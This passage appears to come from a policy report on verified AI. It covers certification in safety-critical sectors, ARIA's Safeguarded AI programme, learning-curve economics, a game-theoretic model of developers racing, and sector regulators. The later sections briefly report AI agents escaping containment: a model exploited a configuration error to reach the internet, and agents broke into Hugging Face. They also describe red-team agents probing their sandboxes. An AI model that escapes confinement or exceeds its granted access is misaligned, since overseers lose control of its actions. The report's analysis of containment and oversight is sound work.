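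AI makes this kind of error easier to repeat. A single redesign made MCAS's classification out of date, and a supplier may replace the model behind a grid operator's assistant several times a year. If a regulator had classed the assistant as harmless because it only found documents, somebody would have to check after each update that it still did nothing else.

### Machine learning in cockpits, trains and reactors

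An examiner learns very little about a neural network from DO-178C's tests. A network can run almost every line of its code while processing a single picture, so the developer could meet the Level C testing rule with one test. The network's behavior depends on its millions of weights, and nobody can trace each weight back to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore worked out what additional evidence machine learning needs. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data cover them, and check that the trained model performs well on data not used in training. EASA sorts systems by how much they take over from people. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 works with a person as a team, and Level 3 acts with much greater independence. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels. EASA and the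 avionics maker Collins Aerospace have also studied how formal methods could support such approvals, for example by proving that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output.

The 2024 roadmap of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in flight. The FAA wants to start with simpler, low-risk uses and gain experience. The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019, and they too have concentrated on models that no longer change. Using such models avoids the problem banks face when a supplier changes a model they have already checked.

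Collision avoidance shows how cautious the aviation industry is. The official aviation standard for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system, is based on large tables of advice. Researchers trained neural networks to compress those tables, and the networks became the usual test for verifiers. The tables, however, are easier to approve.

The railway standard EN 50128 was more explicit, listing artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 1 to 4. Siemens and partners in Germany have since studied how to make a safety argument for driverless regional trains. These trains need to recognise people and obstacles on open track, a problem that a sealed metro like Line 14 largely avoids.

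Nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles for AI in 2024 that emphasise matching safeguards to the consequences of failure and keeping people responsible. The same year, Diablo Canyon's owner announced a generative AI tool to help staff search the plant's documents, much as Genie does at the Californian grid operator. The owner could introduce this tool far faster than a digital protection system because the tool doesn't control the reactor.

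Certification already comes close to excluding unverified AI from the most critical functions in these sectors. No rule explicitly limits these functions to verified AI, but developers can't currently produce the evidence required to certify a large neural network at the top tier. Frontier developers can ignore this restriction because hardly any of their revenue comes from systems such as flight-control computers.

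### Are foundation models getting an exemption?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies are escaping the standards that other dangerous technologies have to meet. In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then show that a particular system stays below that threshold. Their model is Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people per year, similar to the ordinary risks of life. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate the risks but not decide which ones are acceptable.

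According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies now set their own limits, often in terms of what a model can do, and borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering without its content. A safety case is normally a structured argument that a system meets a given safety target in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework instead uses a safety case to set the target.

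Safety integrity levels (SILs) limit how often a safety function may fail. At SIL 1, the lowest level, a function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail on at most 10% of the occasions when it is needed. At SIL 4, the highest, the limit is 0.01%. Bengio and colleagues cite a 19% rate of potentially harmful medical answers, which would exceed even the SIL 1 limit, though the comparison is rough because answering questions is different from performing an emergency shutdown.

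Khlaaf and Myers West's charge that foundation models have been exempted from safety certification fits defence better than civil aviation. Their main examples are military, such as an American task force that relied on capability tests and was replaced by a unit for rapid experiments. EASA and the FAA haven't given foundation models a comparable exemption. The established system is also less independent than their account suggests, since the FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees.

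A deeper problem with applying traditional thresholds to a general assistant is that it has no single setting. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers judge a product where people will use it. A humanoid robot needs gentle hands in a care home, while in a factory it may matter most that maintenance workers can switch the same robot off. Developers of frontier systems, which could be used anywhere, instead test for general dangers such as help with biological weapons or an ability to escape control. Khlaaf and Myers West consider many of these dangers speculative and treat misuse as separate from safety. Their approach is therefore strong for a model in a hospital or a missile system, but weak for an attacker who uses the model from home.

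McDermid and colleagues would rather combine the two approaches. They suggest, among other things, examining AI safeguards for common-mode failures, in which supposedly separate protections fail together. Suppose a developer has two filters, each of which misses one dangerous request in 100. If they fail independently, only one request in 10,000 gets past both. But if they use the same underlying model and share a blind spot, as many as one in 100 could get through. Aircraft engineers have looked for such shared weaknesses for decades, and a frontier developer could do the same without first proving anything about the model.

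## Can a niche market make verified AI competitive in general use?

A niche market could make verified AI cheaper, but that alone is unlikely to make it competitive with general-purpose models. Utilities and hospitals might have to commission tens of thousands of separate systems before the price fell tenfold, because some of the work on each system can't be reused for the next. In 2024 the British funder ARIA set out to test whether such sectors would adopt verified AI, but it dropped most of that test before getting a result. Frontier systems have also become much better at writing proofs, which lowers the cost of verified AI whether or not a niche market exists.

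### How a technology leaves its niche

René Kemp, Johan Schot and Remco Hoogma set out the theory of protected niches in a 1998 paper on cleaner technologies such as electric cars. A new technology usually performs worse than an established one that has had decades of investment, so it would fail in open competition. In a niche, subsidies, rules or unusual customers temporarily protect it while engineers find out what breaks, users find out what it is good for, and suppliers and regulators begin to adapt.

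Solar panels, for example, grew from a niche market into general use. Their first important customers, in the late 1950s, were satellite builders, who would pay very high prices because little else could power a satellite for years. Panels later spread to remote telephone equipment, pocket calculators and subsidised rooftops, and they now compete with coal.

Kemp and his co-authors expect a technology to leave its niche if it gets cheaper with use, if one application leads to others, and if the established technology has problems that its makers can't easily fix. Governments also have to withdraw the niche's protection gradually, so that suppliers learn to compete. Exclusive use makes this last condition hard to meet. If the law lets a grid operator run only verified AI, the firms that sell it never have to beat a frontier system on price or performance, and the rule has no provision for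 ending the protection.

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen described another way for a product to move beyond a niche market. Early 5.25-inch disk drives held less than 8-inch drives and cost more per megabyte, so minicomputer makers didn't want them, but desktop computer makers did because the drives were small. The small drives then improved faster than minicomputer makers' needs grew, until they were good enough for minicomputers as well. Established drive makers had mostly ignored the small drives because the desktop market looked too small to matter.

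Like the small disk drives Christensen studied, verified AI is worse than its competitors at most things and better at one. But the entrants he described typically offered something simpler, smaller or cheaper, while verified AI is expensive and hard to make. They also usually moved from less demanding customers to more demanding ones, and verified AI would have to move in the opposite direction.

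Another part of his theory is more encouraging. Once products do more than customers need, he argued, customers choose by reliability instead of performance, then by convenience and finally by price. If frontier systems became more capable than most people needed, developers might start to compete on reliability. Even then, a company that wants a reliable assistant might accept one that makes fewer mistakes, without requiring a proof.

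### How much would the niche have to buy?

Suppose the cost of a verified system falls by 20% each time the total number built so far doubles, which is roughly how the price of solar panels has behaved. After n doublings, the cost is 0.8^n of what it was at the start. For a tenfold fall:

0.8^n = 0.1, so n = log 0.1 / log 0.8 ≈ 10.3

The industry would therefore need about 10.3 doublings, or some 1,280 times its initial output.

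Now suppose the industry has completed 20 systems at £3 million each. This price is a guess, but it is close to the £2.5–3.5 million per team that Ammann's May 2026 call for proposals offers for verifying critical software. To get the price down to £300,000, the industry would have to complete about 25,600 systems. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities and 6,000 hospitals, so each would have to commission nearly three. Even with prices falling along the way, the systems would cost about £11 billion in total, or 190 times the budget of ARIA's programme.

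The early gains come much faster. Three doublings, from 20 systems to 160, would nearly halve the price, and a few enthusiastic utilities and drug companies could plausibly buy that many. A niche market can therefore pay for the early doublings, but it doesn't have enough customers for the last few, which need thousands of new ones.

Counting systems also makes the niche look more productive than it is, because software costs almost nothing to copy. If a manufacturer proves that its infusion pump can't exceed a set dose and then sells 100,000 pumps, it has written one proof. Engineers learn little about proving things unless they write a new proof, so what matters is the number of different systems, which grows little when many hospitals buy the same pump.

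### Is a model of a grid any use elsewhere?

A hospital can't use a power grid's world model to predict how quickly a patient absorbs insulin. But the proof-checker and the general method of barrier certificates would work in both places, and an engineer who had verified one system would probably verify the other more quickly.

This limits how much the learning curve can reduce costs. Suppose, to take an invented split, that £1 million of the £3 million goes on the world model and the rest on proofs and tools. If the cost of proofs and tools falls tenfold but each new domain needs a model built from scratch, the total falls only to £1.2 million. The prospects are better within one domain, because a second grid obeys the same equations as the first with different numbers. Siemens similarly reused its verified metro software from city to city.

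ARIA's researchers want to make more of the work transferable by creating a common mathematical language for models. Dalrymple gave the example of connecting an epidemic model to a power grid model, so that a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. Connecting the two would make them more useful. But anyone verifying a warehouse would still have to find out how that warehouse works.

### Two precedents

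In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The chip looked up intermediate values in a table, and five entries that should have contained a number were empty. When it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, it gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel said that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, but customers were furious, and replacing the chips cost the company $475 million.

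Chip makers then invested heavily in proofs. Intel's rival AMD had the division method of its next processor proved correct, and by 2009 Intel engineers reported that formal verification had largely replaced testing for the part of the Core i7 that does arithmetic. Unlike the customers of most software companies, Intel's customers could demand a replacement, and Intel couldn't fix a finished chip with an update. Intel also sold millions of chips with the same design, so a proof cost little per chip, and everyone already agreed on what division should do.

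Proofs that chips are correct remain partial. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which became public in 2018, let programs infer secrets from how long a processor took to perform operations, and the usual specifications did not cover timing.

The kernel seL4, which protected DARPA's helicopter, had a very different history. In their 2009 paper, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues put the effort of the proof at about 20 person-years, for a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. About 11 of those years went on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods that others could reuse. They estimated that the proof for a similar new kernel would take only 6. (Ammann's call gives a total of 27 person-years, which may include other work.)

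So the researchers did learn, and the second kernel should have cost much less. Yet seL4 stayed mostly in specialised uses such as military vehicles, while OKL4, an unverified kernel from the same family, went into more than a billion phones. A kernel is also only part of an operating system. Supporting screens, printers and ordinary apps still takes millions of lines of other code, which nobody has verified.

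The histories of chip verification and seL4 give little support to the idea that verified AI could start in a niche market and spread to general use. Chip verification spread because a failure in the mass market was expensive for the company that caused it, while seL4 had a good niche but didn't spread beyond it. This suggests that making frontier developers pay for the harm their systems do could matter more for verified AI than finding the right first customer.

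### ARIA's test

Dalrymple's 2024 plan for the Safeguarded AI programme took adoption seriously. He wrote that a system's safety doesn't matter unless it is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". He divided the main work into three strands, and each was supposed to refute one claim by sceptics:

| Claim | Planned answer | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A modelling tool that experts in a field can use without being mathematicians | Fully funded and expanded |
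| AI that provably meets a specification can't compete economically | A verified controller that beats unverified ones in simulation | Cancelled |
| Nobody would really use it | An organisation that runs it in production | Second phase for physical systems dropped; now about cybersecurity |

The first applications had to be difficult because they had many interacting parts, not because scientists didn't understand them. Unreliability had to be holding AI back already, and there had to be an existing method to compare with. Solving the problem also had to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. After early feedback, Dalrymple made the call for applications earlier so that customers' needs could shape the tools.

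Nine teams started on this strand in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project, SAGEflex, deals with the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that will soon be connected to the British grid. By changing when they use power, these devices could do the work of several large power stations, but no central computer could easily direct them all. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each device instead learns by trial and error to make its own decisions while cooperating with the others. The researchers say grid operators haven't adopted this method because it has no safety guarantee.

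That is encouraging for the beachhead, since a proof might win a customer whom performance alone could not. However, the claim comes from people who were about to supply the guarantees, not from an operator who had promised to buy them. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project's website, lists two main outputs from 2026 but no deployment. One is a method for coordinating large numbers of devices without overloading the network. The other uses reinforcement learning to cap the power of an AI data centre's processors from moment to moment, which could help steady the grid's frequency.

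SAILS, the project on drug supply, got closer to customers. Its team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled their processes mathematically and picked out the most promising uses. Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, wrote in May 2026 that the company was developing and testing follow-up systems with chemical and drug firms, and was looking for partners in other industries. He gave no results, so this is evidence that firms are interested, but not yet that they will pay for a proof.

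In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, which it had planned to fund with £18 million to a single non-profit. Dalrymple told ARIA he had realised he would probably choose none of the applicants. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills the money was meant to develop.

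This was a sensible way to save £18 million, but it also cancelled the strand's comparison of verified and unverified controllers, which was supposed to show that a verified one could perform better. A frontier model's skill at proofs doesn't show that, so someone still has to build both controllers and compare them.

The programme then dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems, though the existing projects could finish. According to Ammann's programme page, the aim had been to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than offering everyone a general-purpose chat model. That made sense while developers might still decide to keep dangerous models off the open market, but progress had since "falsified" the hypothesis that they would.

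In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann moved the £18 million into the toolkit, which will be open source. One question she hasn't answered is how to get other people to build on it after the programme ends. By November the programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including one to protect code on millions of Android devices. If that project succeeds, verification will have reached the mass market without first being used in a niche such as power stations.

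ARIA's experience therefore doesn't prove that nobody would use verified AI. Two years of work produced useful models and attracted interest from companies. But expanding from a niche market into general use requires a patient funder, and even ARIA, which was created to make long-term bets, turned to work it considered more urgent when frontier AI advanced faster than it had planned for.

### Frontier systems that write proofs

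A small program can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Developers can also use the checker's results as a training signal. This signal is harder to cheat than a set of tests because a proof must cover every case.

Progress has been fast. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, her 2025 reply to the sceptics, Ammann noted that scores on miniF2F, a set of formal problems based largely on mathematics competitions, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. A larger benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, also from 2025, is closer to engineering. It contains 12,504 formal specifications, and the model has to write a program together with a proof that the program meets the specification. Ammann's call gives the success rates for off-the-shelf models:

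| Language | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus (for programs in Rust) | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

Dafny does best partly because its software fills in many proof steps, while in Lean the author usually has to write more of them. The problems also differ between the languages. On an older set of Dafny problems, Bursuc and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved since, so all these figures are probably too low now.

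Benchmark problems are mostly short, but AI has also verified some real code. In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described how an AI agent had rewritten zlib, a compression library used in a great many programs, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A few years earlier, this would have been a serious research project for people.

The budgets in Ammann's call show costs shifting from labour to computing. A team of four working for 15 months provides 5 person-years, less than a fifth of the call's figure of 27 for seL4. The call also allows up to about £200,000 of computing for each eight-week cycle, or £1.6 million over eight cycles, around half of a typical project's budget. Researchers haven't yet shown that such a team can verify something as hard as seL4. If one does, computers will have replaced most of the labour, and the cost of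 a proof will depend heavily on the price of computing.

Costs could fall and demand could grow without a protected niche. The 1,280-fold growth in output was one way to cut costs tenfold, but a better frontier model can cut them as much for everyone at once, including developers outside the niche. Demand could also come from ordinary programming. Ammann mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, which might take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Few people would want to read that much quickly generated code, and a proof would let them read only the specification.

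These savings don't extend to specifications. A compression program's specification can be one line, "decompressing returns the original", and anyone can see that it is what a user wants. A specification for a hospital's triage system could fill a book, and doctors would disagree about it. Even processors are hard to specify, because manuals often describe their behaviour in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. Ammann says that when AI does the proving, people have to place their trust mainly in the specifications and assumptions, so those need more careful checking than before. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that more advanced AI will remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to verification.

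Easier proofs will therefore spread verified software sooner than verified AI. A proof about zlib doesn't show how the agent that wrote it will behave on its next task. Verified software and verified AI overlap when an AI can affect the world only by submitting code, and a gatekeeper runs the code only if its proof passes. Programming may be the only very large market where this is practical, because the world model has to describe only a computer.

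### Do verified tools lose to machine learning?

Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verified software is "uncompetitive" with machine learning. This is surely right for tasks such as recognising a face or drafting a letter. Nobody has managed to write down rules for what a face looks like, which is why engineers turned to machine learning.

In a comment on Ammann's article, Steve Omohundro says that nobody needs to give up machine learning, because a gatekeeper can check what a large model produces. This answers the objection wherever a solution is easier to check than to find, as with schedules for power stations, but not in the case of the letter, because there is nothing to check it against.

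Ammann replies that each application may be narrow, but the same workflow can produce a great many of them. Whether they could together compete with a general model depends on how much each additional application costs. Suppose a company uses a general assistant for 1,000 different tasks. At £3 million each, verified replacements would cost £3 billion, and even after a hundredfold fall they would cost £30 million. Getting the assistant to do another task takes only as long as typing a request. Ammann's workflow could compete where thousands of companies share the same task, such as scheduling deliveries, but it will struggle with the many less common tasks that make general models so convenient.

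It also can't produce an application for a task that nobody can specify, however easy proofs become to produce. Ammann accepts this for chatbots. One commenter asked her what fraction of economically valuable work would be left, and nobody has a good estimate. Dalrymple's 2024 model of how rival developers might cooperate assumed that, after a successful programme, the safe route would be worth about 20% as much as unconstrained AI. On those figures, verified AI would be a valuable industry but would still lose most of the market.

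Another commenter complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when arguing that they are important. The complaint is fair to some advocates, and a niche strategy needs a way to get from closed domains to general AI. The same commenter called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. That was harsh in early 2025, less than a year after the main paper, but the grid demonstration still hasn't happened, and ARIA is no longer planning a new round of projects that might provide it.

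Verified tools may not have to beat frontier systems to spread, because frontier systems can use them. An assistant could draft a grid operator's emails unaided but send its proposed schedule to a verified checker. Verified tools seem more likely to become widely used this way than by replacing the assistant. The checker would make the schedule safer, but the assistant's other work would have no guarantee.

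## Would success in niches change what frontier developers choose?

Success in niches would probably not be enough to make frontier developers restrict themselves to verified AI. The most detailed argument that it might help is a game-theoretic model in Dalrymple's 2024 plan for the ARIA programme. In that model, developers' choices depend mostly on how long the safe route takes and how dangerous the usual route is, and much less on what verified AI earns in the meantime. Some developers paused or called for a slower pace in 2026, but they did so after dangerous incidents, not because verified AI had become profitable.

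### A game between two developers

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose once between a safe design and a mainstream one. Dalrymple values an accident at 0 for both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI that works as intended at 1. A player that chooses the safe design gives up most of AI's earnings for some years while it builds defences against dangerous AI. After that, it can use AI freely.

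| Variable | Meaning | Dalrymple's value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Length of the wait | 10 years |
| α₀ | What safe designs earn during the wait, as a share of what mainstream AI would earn | 16.9% |
| γ | Value today of £1 received in a year | 1/1.0533, or about £0.95 |
| β | Value left for a player who loses the race to mainstream AI that works | 10% |
| Accident chance, safe design | | 0.6% |
| Accident chance, mainstream design | | 50% |
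| Chance that a safe player beats a mainstream one | | 5% |

The first step is to calculate α, the value of the safe route as a share of mainstream AI's value. Suppose mainstream AI would earn £1 a year for ever. A pound received in t years is worth γ^t today, so the first T years make up this share of the total value:

(integral of γ^t from 0 to T) / (integral of γ^t from 0 to ∞) = 1 − γ^T

The later years make up the rest, γ^T. A safe player earns only α₀ of the first part but all of the second, so:

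α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

For a 10-year wait, γ^T is about 0.595, so α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66. Most of that comes from the years after the wait, and the niches add only about 0.07.

The payoffs follow from the table:

- **Both safe.** There is a 99.4% chance of avoiding an accident, and losing to a safe rival costs almost nothing because Dalrymple assumes that the winner shares the benefits. Each player gets about 0.66.
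- **Mainstream against a safe rival.** The defector wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident half the time, which gives 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The 5% chance that the safe rival wins and shares adds 0.03, for a total of 0.51.
- **Both mainstream.** Half the time there is no accident. Each player is then equally likely to get 1 or 0.1, so the payoff is 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 0.28.
- **Safe against a mainstream rival.** The safe player usually loses and keeps a tenth of the value if there is no accident (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1). Adding the 5% chance of winning gives 0.08.

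### Why the game has two stable outcomes

These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters. Together they can catch a stag, but either of them can leave to catch a hare, and the one who stays then gets nothing. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives the hunters 3 each for the stag, 1 each if both chase hares, and 2 to a hunter who chases a hare while the other stays. Dalrymple's payoffs rank the outcomes in the same order.

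An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither developer can gain by changing their choice alone. If both choose safe designs, a developer who switches to a mainstream design sees their payoff fall from 0.66 to 0.51. If both choose mainstream designs, a developer who switches to a safe design sees their payoff fall from 0.28 to 0.08. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although both developers prefer the one with safe designs.

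In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons to explain the difference. Suppose a bomb costs 1 to build and lets a country take 2 from a rival that has none. Each country does better by building one whether or not its rival does, so both spend 1 and gain nothing. Deciding whether to use the bombs is more like a stag hunt, because under mutual assured destruction neither country wants to attack if it expects the other to hold back.

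Trust therefore matters a great deal in a stag hunt. On Dalrymple's numbers, the safe design is the better choice only for a player that thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to choose it too. This figure and the variations that follow are new calculations using his formulas.

### How much would the niches have to earn?

With a 10-year wait, mutual safety is stable even if the niches earn nothing. The safe players still get everything that comes after the wait, and a defector risks a 50% chance of an accident. The niches begin to matter only if the wait is longer than about 13 years or mainstream AI is less dangerous. This table shows the lowest α₀ at which a player does better by staying safe, given that its rival does too:

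| Accident chance with mainstream AI | 5-year wait | 10-year wait | 15-year wait | 20-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 23% |
| 40% | 0% | 3% | 27% | 39% |
| 30% | 0% | 28% | 46% | 55% |
| 20% | 16% | 53% | 65% | 70% |
| 10% | 61% | 78% | 83% | 86% |

Dalrymple's stated conditions for cooperation, a wait of less than 15 years and earnings above 5%, are slightly too loose. At exactly 15 years and 5%, staying safe is worth 0.48 and defecting is worth 0.50. With earnings of 5%, cooperation requires a wait of no more than about 14 years.

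Higher earnings also make cooperation less risky. With a 10-year wait and no earnings from the niches, a player needs to be 70% confident that its rival will cooperate before doing so itself. If the niches earn half as much as mainstream AI, it needs to be only 41% confident. This is the best argument in the model for a beachhead, because a profitable niche would make developers less afraid of being the only one to hold back.

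Hardening infrastructure, for example with verified firewalls and limits on pumps, could make cooperation more difficult by reducing the chance that mainstream AI ends in catastrophe. With Dalrymple's other numbers, a player does better by defecting once that chance drops below about 34%. At 30%, a defector gets 0.70 and a player who stays safe gets 0.66, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A 30% chance of catastrophe would still be appalling, but low enough to tempt someone who expected to win.

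This is not a good reason to oppose hardening. If both players would choose mainstream AI anyway, cutting the chance of an accident from 50% to 30% raises each player's payoff from 0.28 to 0.39. Hardening does harm in the model only if it breaks an agreement that the players would otherwise keep, and frontier developers have no such agreement.

### A verified product is not the safe choice

Choosing the safe design means using frontier AI "only via assemblages that provide quantitative safety guarantees", so a developer that sells a verified controller to electricity companies and an unrestricted assistant to everyone else has chosen the mainstream design. If its rival does the same, both still get the outcome worth 0.28. The controllers may bring in some extra money, but that gives neither a reason to withdraw its assistant.

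This outcome would remain stable even if success in the niches raised α₀ to 100%, so that safe designs earned as much as mainstream ones. A developer that switched to the safe design alone would get only 0.10, because it would still lose the race 95% of the time. Niche profits can make switching together more attractive, but they can't make it worthwhile for one developer to switch first.

Dalrymple hoped to influence developers mainly by changing their beliefs. According to the description of his chart in a later version of the 2024 plan, the perception at that time was of a 30-year wait with earnings of 3%. On those numbers, both players would rather race than cooperate, which is called deadlock. He hoped a successful programme would change the perception to 13 years and 6%, which would make the game a stag hunt.

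Nearly all of this improvement comes from the shorter wait. If developers expected a 13-year wait, the game would be a stag hunt even if they still expected earnings of only 3%. If they still expected a 30-year wait, they would remain in deadlock even if they expected earnings of 6%. This is a problem for the beachhead, because a profitable grid controller would mostly be evidence about earnings. It would be much weaker evidence about how many years the world needs to defend itself against dangerous AI, which also depends on things like biological laboratories and old pumps. Faster proof-writing by frontier systems might shorten the wait, but developers could observe that without anyone running a grid on verified AI.

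### What the model leaves out

Dalrymple calls his model the simplest possible one. Its simplicity helps show which assumptions matter, and several of them make cooperation look easier than it would be.

Trust is harder to establish among more than two developers. Suppose there are five, each choosing independently, and any one defector does as much damage as the single rival's defection in the two-player model. A developer who needs to be 57% sure that nobody will defect must then be about 87% sure that each of the other four won't.

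The players also choose only once, whereas a real agreement would involve many decisions over ten years. Repeated decisions could help sustain cooperation, because a developer could respond if it saw a rival cheating. Rivals can also talk, which is particularly useful in a stag hunt because neither wants to defect if it trusts the other to cooperate. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that the three companies had already been working together for several weeks. But the threat of retaliation does little to deter cheating if one developer can get decisively ahead before the others notice.

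The accident rates are guesses. Dalrymple chose 50% for mainstream AI because it is the least confident estimate, according to a mathematical argument in a footnote, so it represents ignorance more than evidence. Cooperation also requires both developers to believe that estimate. A developer who put the chance of an accident at 10% would expect a payoff of 0.89 from choosing the mainstream design and 0.66 from staying safe. Its more worried rival could predict this and would then do better to choose the mainstream design too, so one optimistic developer is enough to prevent cooperation.

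Impatience has a similar effect. Dalrymple discounts future earnings at 5.33% a year, the American central bank's interest rate, but investors in a risky AI company may want a much higher return. At 10%, with his other numbers unchanged, defecting is worth 0.50 and staying safe 0.48. He also tried a rate of 1%, at which defecting is worth more than staying safe only if the chance of an accident is below about 9%.

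Perhaps the model's most serious omission is any way to check whether a rival is complying. Elsewhere in the plan, Dalrymple imagined that countries and companies could use the programme's tools to check certificates from each other's AI systems. This would work for the systems they disclosed, but a valid proof about one system can't show that its owner isn't training another in a different data centre. An agreement would therefore also need inspections or some way to track chips.

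In the United States, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will monitor the safety of models, but they won't check whether a company uses frontier AI only with guarantees, because no company has promised to do that.

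In May 2026 Ammann judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that still looks right. Governments had already begun to move away from the subject by 2025, when the G7's statement on AI dealt almost entirely with benefits after previous years' work on risks, according to Lawfare. In November 2026 President Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

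The United States and China do cooperate on some risks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and that American officials expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. Neither measure requires either country to give up earnings or stop racing, which is presumably why they could agree.

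### What moved developers in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. They warned that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That description fits both a stag hunt, in which a developer would slow down if it were sure that its rivals would too, and a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would not slow down even then.

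*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how, two months later, the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single Saturday, even if it meant somewhat less growth. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say this, since it gains if its rivals believe it and slow down.

Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than statements. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, as Huamani and Chan report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). It also stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI paused without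 waiting for its rivals, but for far less time than Dalrymple's ten years.

Fear of what AI might do seems to have driven these decisions. The leaders made their statements two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, as Huamani and Chan note, after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of a threat to humanity. Not every call to slow down was a response to an incident, since the employees worried that companies might soon automate AI research. None of these people gave the profits from verified AI as a reason.

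In Dalrymple's model, incidents might matter more than profits because they make developers think that mainstream AI is more dangerous. With a 10-year wait, raising the perceived chance of an accident from 30% to 40% lowers the niche earnings needed for cooperation from 28% to 3% of mainstream AI's earnings. An incident could therefore do as much for cooperation as a huge new industry. The effect may not last, though, because developers could decide that they have fixed the problem.

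The comparison is a little unfair to verified AI, which had hardly any profits in 2026 for developers to notice, so the year's events can't show how developers would respond if it became a large business. But the developers who were worried enough to act that year didn't choose the safe design in Dalrymple's sense. They asked for a slower pace, which isn't an option in his model, and OpenAI resumed training frontier systems after tightening its security.

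OpenAI's repairs suggest another way for verification to reach frontier developers. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw, in the common data-compression tool Brotli, could let an attacker run their own code on the computer. A proof of memory safety like the quadcopter's rules out the usual causes of such flaws, and compression tools are small enough for such a proof to be realistic.

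A developer worried about escaping agents therefore has a reason to pay for proofs about the software that confines them, regardless of what electricity companies or hospitals buy. The proofs would stop helping once the developer released the same model to the public. In Dalrymple's game, that developer would still have chosen the mainstream design.

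## Can regulators of utilities, medicine and finance require verified AI?

Regulators of utilities, medicine and finance could require verified AI for at least some uses, but none of the main rules for these sectors demands a formal proof. Regulators mostly ask for tests, monitoring and a person who stays responsible, and several of their newest documents on AI are only guidance. American electricity regulators have the clearest route to a proof requirement, because they can write binding technical standards and let utilities recover the cost from customers. Such a requirement would limit what grid operators could install, but not what frontier AI developers could train or sell to others.

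| Sector | Regulator and its power | What it asks of AI | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity | FERC approves binding reliability standards, which NERC drafts | Nothing specific to AI, but the general standards apply | Records and audits |
| British gas and electricity | Ofgem sets licence conditions and can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover | Voluntary good practice | Risk assessments, tests, monitoring |
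| US drinking water | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces water safety law | Nothing specific to AI | The utility's own assessment of its risks |
| US medical devices | The FDA decides whether a device may go on sale | The same safety and effectiveness as for other devices | Tests, clinical data, comparison with older devices |
| US banks | Three federal agencies can act against unsafe practices | Non-binding guidance that leaves out generative AI and agents | Validation, comparison with real outcomes, monitoring |
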